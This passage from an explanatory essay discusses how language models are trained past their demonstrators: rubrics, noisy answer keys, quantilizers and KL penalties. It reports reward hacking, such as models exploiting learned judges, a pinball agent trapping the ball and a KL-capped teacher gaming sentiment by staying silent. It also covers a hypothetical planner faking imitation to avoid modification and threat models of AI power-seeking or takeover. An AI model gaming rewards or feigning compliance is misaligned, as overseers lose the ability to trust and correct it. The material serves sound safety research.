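DeepSeek therefore brought demonstrations back for the full model, DeepSeek-R1. The developers first trained it on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style, then used reinforcement learning again with an extra reward for staying in one language. That reward slightly lowered performance, but people preferred the result. They then ran a second round of SFT, on about 800,000 examples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). This round combined the best of the model's own reasoning with examples of writing and other general tasks. In the final stage, they added rewards for helpfulness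 and harmlessness. The developers were now using demonstrations to guide style and general behaviour, and automatic checks to train the model to solve harder problems.

In a 2026 experiment, Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran the same kind of reinforcement learning with an unreliable answer key. The teacher that produced the key, Qwen3-1.7B, scored only 4.3% on AIME problems. They had it answer problems from OMNI-MATH, a separate mathematics set, and kept the answers their filter rated most reliable. About 31% of those were wrong. Training with this key still raised Qwen3-8B's AIME score from 18.9% to 26.6%, compared with 27.4% when the answers were correct. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 10.9% to 22.0%, compared with 22.9% with correct answers.

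The filter was not the main reason for this, since the teacher's answers raised the scores to 26.0% and 19.6% without it. The advantage formula may explain why wrong answers did so little damage. If the key has a wrong answer that the student never gives, all 16 attempts get the same reward and the problem has no effect on training. As with voting, the harm comes mainly from shared errors. When the student sometimes makes the same mistake as the key, training reinforces it.

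### Grading answers instead of writing them

For most tasks, no program can check the result, so people still have to set the standard. AI companies spend heavily on this work. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays its 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. Experts now often write a rubric, or list of grading criteria, instead of writing answers themselves. A language model then uses the rubric to grade each answer from the model being trained, and reinforcement learning uses the total score as the reward.

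For the student with the late assignment, an expert might write a rubric that gives 0.2 points for an apology, 0.2 for a new date, and 0.6 for an honest explanation that takes responsibility. An email that does all three scores 1, one that apologizes and offers a new date but invents an illness scores 0.4, and a brush-off scores 0. The expert doesn't have to write the perfect email, and the same rubric can grade thousands of attempts, including some better than anything the expert would have written. T-REX similarly learned from ranked failures. A rubric also doesn't train the model to copy the expert's typing mistakes or habits of style.

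However, a rubric still depends on the expert's judgement. If the expert forgets to ask for honesty, the invented illness scores as well as the truthful apology. A careless rubric gives the wrong reward to every answer it grades, whereas a careless demonstration is only one example among many. The model checking the answers can also make mistakes, and training will tend to find answers that exploit them.

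The deeper problem arises when experts cannot recognise the better answer. Suppose a model writes two independent answers, each with a probability p of being right, and an expert picks one. If exactly one is right, the expert chooses it with probability q. The chosen answer is then right with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, accuracy rises from 50% to 65%, even if the expert could not have solved the problem alone. At q = 0.5, the expert is guessing and accuracy stays at 50%. If wrong answers tend to be more convincing than right ones, q could drop to 0.4, and accuracy would fall to 45%. Training on these choices would make the model more persuasive and less accurate.

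Judging an answer is an advantage only when it is easier than producing one. People can usually see that an email omits an apology, but they may find it very hard to see that a long proof has a subtle gap or that a medical plan will fail in five years. Breaking a judgement into separate criteria helps experts catch things they can check but might overlook, but not things they don't know to look for.

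The evidence on learned judges is also not very encouraging. Burns and colleagues recovered the least of the gap on predicting people's preferences, the same task on which Wen and colleagues could not transfer their success to a production model. DeepSeek did not use learned judges for reasoning tasks because models exploited them during long training runs. For the same reason, it used them for general tasks only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage.

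### Flawed demonstrations as a starting point

Demonstrations can help a model get started even when another source of information will take it past the demonstrators. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, November 2026) tested how bad demonstrations can be and still help. In one grid puzzle, an agent must find a key, unlock a door, put down the key and fetch a box from the next room. It gets a reward only at the end, which random exploration almost never reaches. An agent without help learned practically nothing.

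The demonstrator was a program written by Claude Sonnet 5.5 that could solve the puzzle. Kadkol and Wong damaged it by replacing one or two of its skills with random actions, then used its attempts to prepare a learning agent in two ways. The first method trained the agent on the actions in successful attempts. The second, value warm-starting, used all the attempts, including failures, to estimate how promising each situation was. With this method, the agent began with the same estimate for every action in a given situation, so it rated holding the key as good but did not favor any next action.

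| Damaged skill | Demonstrator's score | Agent after value warm-starting |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door or picking up the key | about 0.88 | about 0.9, quickly |
| Walking to the door | about 0.56 | about 0.9, after a short delay |
| Walking to the box | about 0.2 | about 0.9, near the end of training |

The agents that copied actions started well, but their scores fell to almost zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps. After 2 million steps, most of those whose demonstrator had one damaged skill had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7. Value warm-starting caused no such drop, and it usually still worked when the demonstrator had two damaged skills. However, when the demonstrator walked at random to both the door and the box, the agent's score levelled off at about 0.6.

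The damaged program also kept suggesting some of the agent's actions during training, so the result can't be attributed to the initial estimates alone. The program's flaws were random actions, which sometimes succeed by luck. A demonstrator who always walked away from the box would have been a harder test and much closer to a systematic human error. The study used no human demonstrators and did not train a language model.

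Starting from demonstrations matters more when the model would rarely earn a reward without them. Every game of Go has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first random games, and human examples gave only a temporary advantage. DeepSeek's base model already solved some AIME problems, so it also had rewards to learn from. In the key-and-box puzzle, by contrast, even a poor demonstrator showed the agent rewards it would almost never have found alone. Demonstrations are probably most useful on long tasks like this one, provided later training can correct the habits the model picks up from them.

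## Arguments for keeping a model close to its demonstrators

Methods that train a model to outperform its demonstrators depend on a reward or a judge, and either can have flaws that nobody notices until the model exploits them. Staying close to human behaviour offers some protection because people often write mediocre answers but very rarely do anything catastrophic. In *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the appeal of a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and does the same, and so would not scheme to take over the world unless its user would.

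This argument requires that demonstrators seldom do serious harm, which is a weaker premise than that their demonstrations are samples from the ideal policy. It also requires that the trained model behave like the demonstrators, and emergent misalignment shows that a developer cannot take this for granted.

### Quantilizers

A model that copies a person perfectly is no more capable than that person. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) is a compromise between copying people and maximising a reward. It ranks the answers people might give by their reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to how often people would give it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI system asked to cure cancer. A maximiser might reduce cancer deaths by spreading another fatal disease, but a quantilizer would be unlikely to,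 because people almost never propose this.

The protection follows from a short proof. Write π_q for the quantilizer's policy and c(x, y) ≥ 0 for the harm an answer does, which the reward may ignore completely. Keeping only a fraction q of the probability multiplies what remains by at most 1/q, so π_q(y|x) ≤ π_H(y|x)/q, and therefore

Σ_y π_q(y|x) c(x, y) ≤ (1/q) Σ_y π_H(y|x) c(x, y)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the human level. If people give a catastrophic answer once in a million times and q = 0.01, the quantilizer gives one at most once in 10,000 times, even if that answer has the highest reward and a maximiser would therefore choose it every time. This limit holds even if the developer does not know which answers are catastrophic. Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same limit on harm earns more reward.

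The proof establishes the factor of 1/q, but the human base rate has to be measured. If people did serious harm once in 100 answers, q = 0.01 would guarantee nothing. Even a guaranteed limit of one in 10,000 is high for a system that answers a billion prompts, because it allows up to 100,000 catastrophes.

Repeated decisions can also weaken the bound. If a catastrophe requires a particular sequence of three choices, and the system quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.01, that sequence can become 100³, or a million, times as likely as it is for a person, so a one-in-a-million catastrophe could become certain. If each choice instead does separate harm, the total stays within 100 times the human level. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilizers to sequences of decisions, with a polynomial-time algorithm.

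Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined actions with hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose one human action in 100 does enormous good that the reward does not measure, and another does equally enormous harm. People do no harm on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose only the harmful action. Carey proved that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* treats this as the right model for a fully autonomous system, whose actions can have complex effects far into the future.

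Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulations with deliberately faulty rewards. In a pinball game, the reinforcement learning agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely. The quantilizers imitated only the highest-scoring human attempts, which is a form of filtered SFT. Their true performance was better than the reinforcement learning agents' in all three simulations. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the simulation of a hopping robot. In the other two they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the one task where the theory gave them a guarantee. The pinball quantilizers may have had too little data, since the best tenth of the 380 recorded games is only 38.

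### Divergence penalties

Developers of language models more often use the objective behind DPO, in which reinforcement learning maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from an imitating model, π_ref. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, name ChatGPT as the most prominent example. The best policy under this objective is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this policy as the result of starting with the imitating model as a prior and updating it on the evidence that the answer should be good.

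When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy makes no answer more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under π_ref. A quantilizer has the same kind of bound, with 1/q in place of e^(1/β). With β = 0.1, e^(1/β) is about 22,000, so the probability of a one-in-a-million answer could rise to up to 2.2%.

A limit on KL divergence alone gives a much weaker guarantee than a quantilizer does, because KL divergence is an average and doesn't cap how many times more likely any single answer can become. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence from the demonstrators of at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the demonstrators would cause a catastrophe with a probability of one in a million, the quantilizer would cause it with a probability of at most 0.01%, while another policy within the same divergence limit could cause it with a probability of 38%.

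Developers no longer always use the penalty. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) says it is commonly added when training on rewards that a program can check, but *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows other recent work in setting β to zero. Some developers also periodically replace π_ref with the current model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that k rounds of training with these resets at strength β have the same ideal solution as a single round at strength β/k. But in its experiments, resetting the reference produced higher true reward than a single round did, so letting the model move further from the original reference is not always worse in practice.

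How well the penalty works depends on the kind of errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows. Suppose the imitating model has a one-in-100-million chance of producing an answer whose reward is mistakenly above 10,000. Raising that chance to one in 1,000 adds about 10 or more to the average reward but only about 0.01 nats to the divergence. The model then scores far higher while staying almost identical to the imitator, but its answers are no more useful.

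Kwa and colleagues also proved a result that supports the penalty. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the best policy as good as the developer likes. The two reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. Using the most highly rated text they could find 1% of the time would have required a divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality. A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward, but a capped reward can still favour the wrong answers.

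### When the imitator is uncertain

The penalty keeps the model close to π_ref, but the developer wants it to stay close to the people π_ref imitates. Cohen and colleagues argue that these can be very different. Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitator presses it 1% of the time because its training data can't rule out that people would. Its SFT loss is still nearly perfect. A model that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because they never press the button.

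Their main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could explain the data and gives shorter programs more weight. One program might describe the demonstrators well, and a second might add a clause that makes it start maximising reward after some event that has never happened before. Both programs fit the past data equally well. If the clause takes 20 bits, the imitator must give the second program about a millionth of the first one's weight. A model trained by reinforcement learning can behave normally until the event occurs and follow the clause from then on. Its total divergence from the imitator is at most 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it runs.

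A realistic clause would be longer, but its length does not depend on how careful the demonstrators were. More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which Cohen and colleagues prove happens extremely slowly.

In a practical test, the researchers used the language model Mixtral both as the imitator and as a simulated student. A second model, the teacher, was rewarded when the student's replies had positive sentiment. The teacher's total divergence from Mixtral was capped at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With the 20-nat cap, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the sentiment scorer rated as neutral, so the teacher reliably earned a moderate reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few silent turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same cap.

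GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original Mixtral a better teacher than the 20-nat version in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat version in 84.7%. The 10-nat version beat the 20-nat version 82.3% of the time, so a tighter cap reduced the damage.

Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has such a silent teacher, and infer that Mixtral overestimates how often people behave this way. They are probably right, but they did not measure the human rate, and scraped web text may well contain broken transcripts with empty turns. Silence is also far from catastrophic. The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can exploit simple behaviour to which an imitator still assigns some probability, but it does not test whether the highest-reward behaviour tends to be simple, which the theorem also requires.

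Cohen and colleagues' solution is a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data gives it. If one explanation gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the imitator uses 0.7 and 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator's probabilities for actions are never higher than the demonstrators', so a model within a given divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the demonstrators. They summarise the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The guarantee has been proved, but nobody knows how to build a practical version of the imitator.

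### Is imitation itself safe?

Reinforcement learning causes the problems in these examples by searching for possibilities to which the imitator assigns low probability. A developer could avoid this by using the imitator alone. Christiano objects that most systems cannot copy people exactly, and the closest copy they can manage may be bad. In his example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over 5% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as the person does. Because the person never stacks slowly, the robot's closest imitation is to knock the blocks over every time.

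This is the earlier problem of a student that cannot represent its expert, but here it also affects safety. The robot does only what its demonstrator sometimes does, but it constantly repeats a failure that the demonstrator makes occasionally, which would be dangerous if the failure were harmful. The objection is weaker for language models, which can produce any text a person can, unless they lack the knowledge or reasoning behind it. Christiano suggests going back to maximisation, for example by inferring the person's goal or having someone rate the behaviour, though this brings back the risk of a faulty reward.

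In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) worries that a more capable imitator could seek power that no demonstrator sought. Human decisions involve planning, so a model that predicts them well may learn to plan, though probably not exactly as humans do. A person may plan only a few years ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, whereas the model might learn a simpler kind of planning without those limits. Krueger is very unsure how serious this risk is and notes that small errors in imitation may be harmless.

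*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives the fullest defence. Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a model that did would be imitating humans extremely poorly. In reply to Krueger, they point out that even the most determined people do not try to take over the world to make sure they succeed, so the training data already contradict the idea that people plan without limits. A model that planned like a human in most situations and without limits in a few would also be more complicated than one that always planned like a human. If a small change to the model would make it fit people better, training should find that change.

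This argument is strong for a well-trained imitator, but it is not a proof about neural networks. A network might learn to plan in general before it learns the human limits on planning, and it could be dangerous in the meantime. The data also cover human behavior only in situations people have faced.

Cohen and Hutter also respond to the worry that a model might contain a planner with its own goals, which imitates people during training only to avoid modification. They reply that such a planner would have no reason to believe its choices affect anything outside the current computation. They also argue that its only contribution during training would be to approve the imitating part's output, so training should gradually replace it with something simpler. They admit that this second point is not decisive and depends on the network's design. The first point may be weaker for language models,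 whose training text includes many descriptions of how developers train and deploy language models.

Their conclusion covers only the risk of human extinction from systems trained purely to imitate. They think reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods are much more dangerous, so Cohen's two positions are consistent. An imitator that gives a disastrous action a one-in-a-million chance will rarely take it, but an agent rewarded for finding such actions may take it every time.

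### The price in usefulness

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests approximating a quantilizer simply by sampling 1/q answers from a model of human text and keeping the best. The number of samples grows much faster than the benefit. With q = 0.01, the system needs 100 samples to find a roughly one-in-100 answer by human standards. Finding a one-in-a-million answer takes about a million samples and also loosens the limit on harm to a million times the human level. A quantilizer strong enough to find brilliant solutions reliably has no guarantee against catastrophes if the two are equally rare among people.

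A reply to the post argues that the fair comparison is with other systems of similar power, which may have no limit on harm. It also suggests training a new model on the selected answers, so that the developer has to draw the extra samples only once. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach would limit performance, and hope for a system that is "decently-superhuman" without being catastrophic. Their approach would presumably rule out some of the gains that AlphaGo Zero made by abandoning human games.

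Christiano suggests improving the demonstrations instead, by having the model imitate a person who works with AI tools. Each new model could then help people produce better demonstrations for the next. But the evidence that people rarely cause catastrophes comes from people without such tools, so a developer would have to check that this is also true of people who have them.
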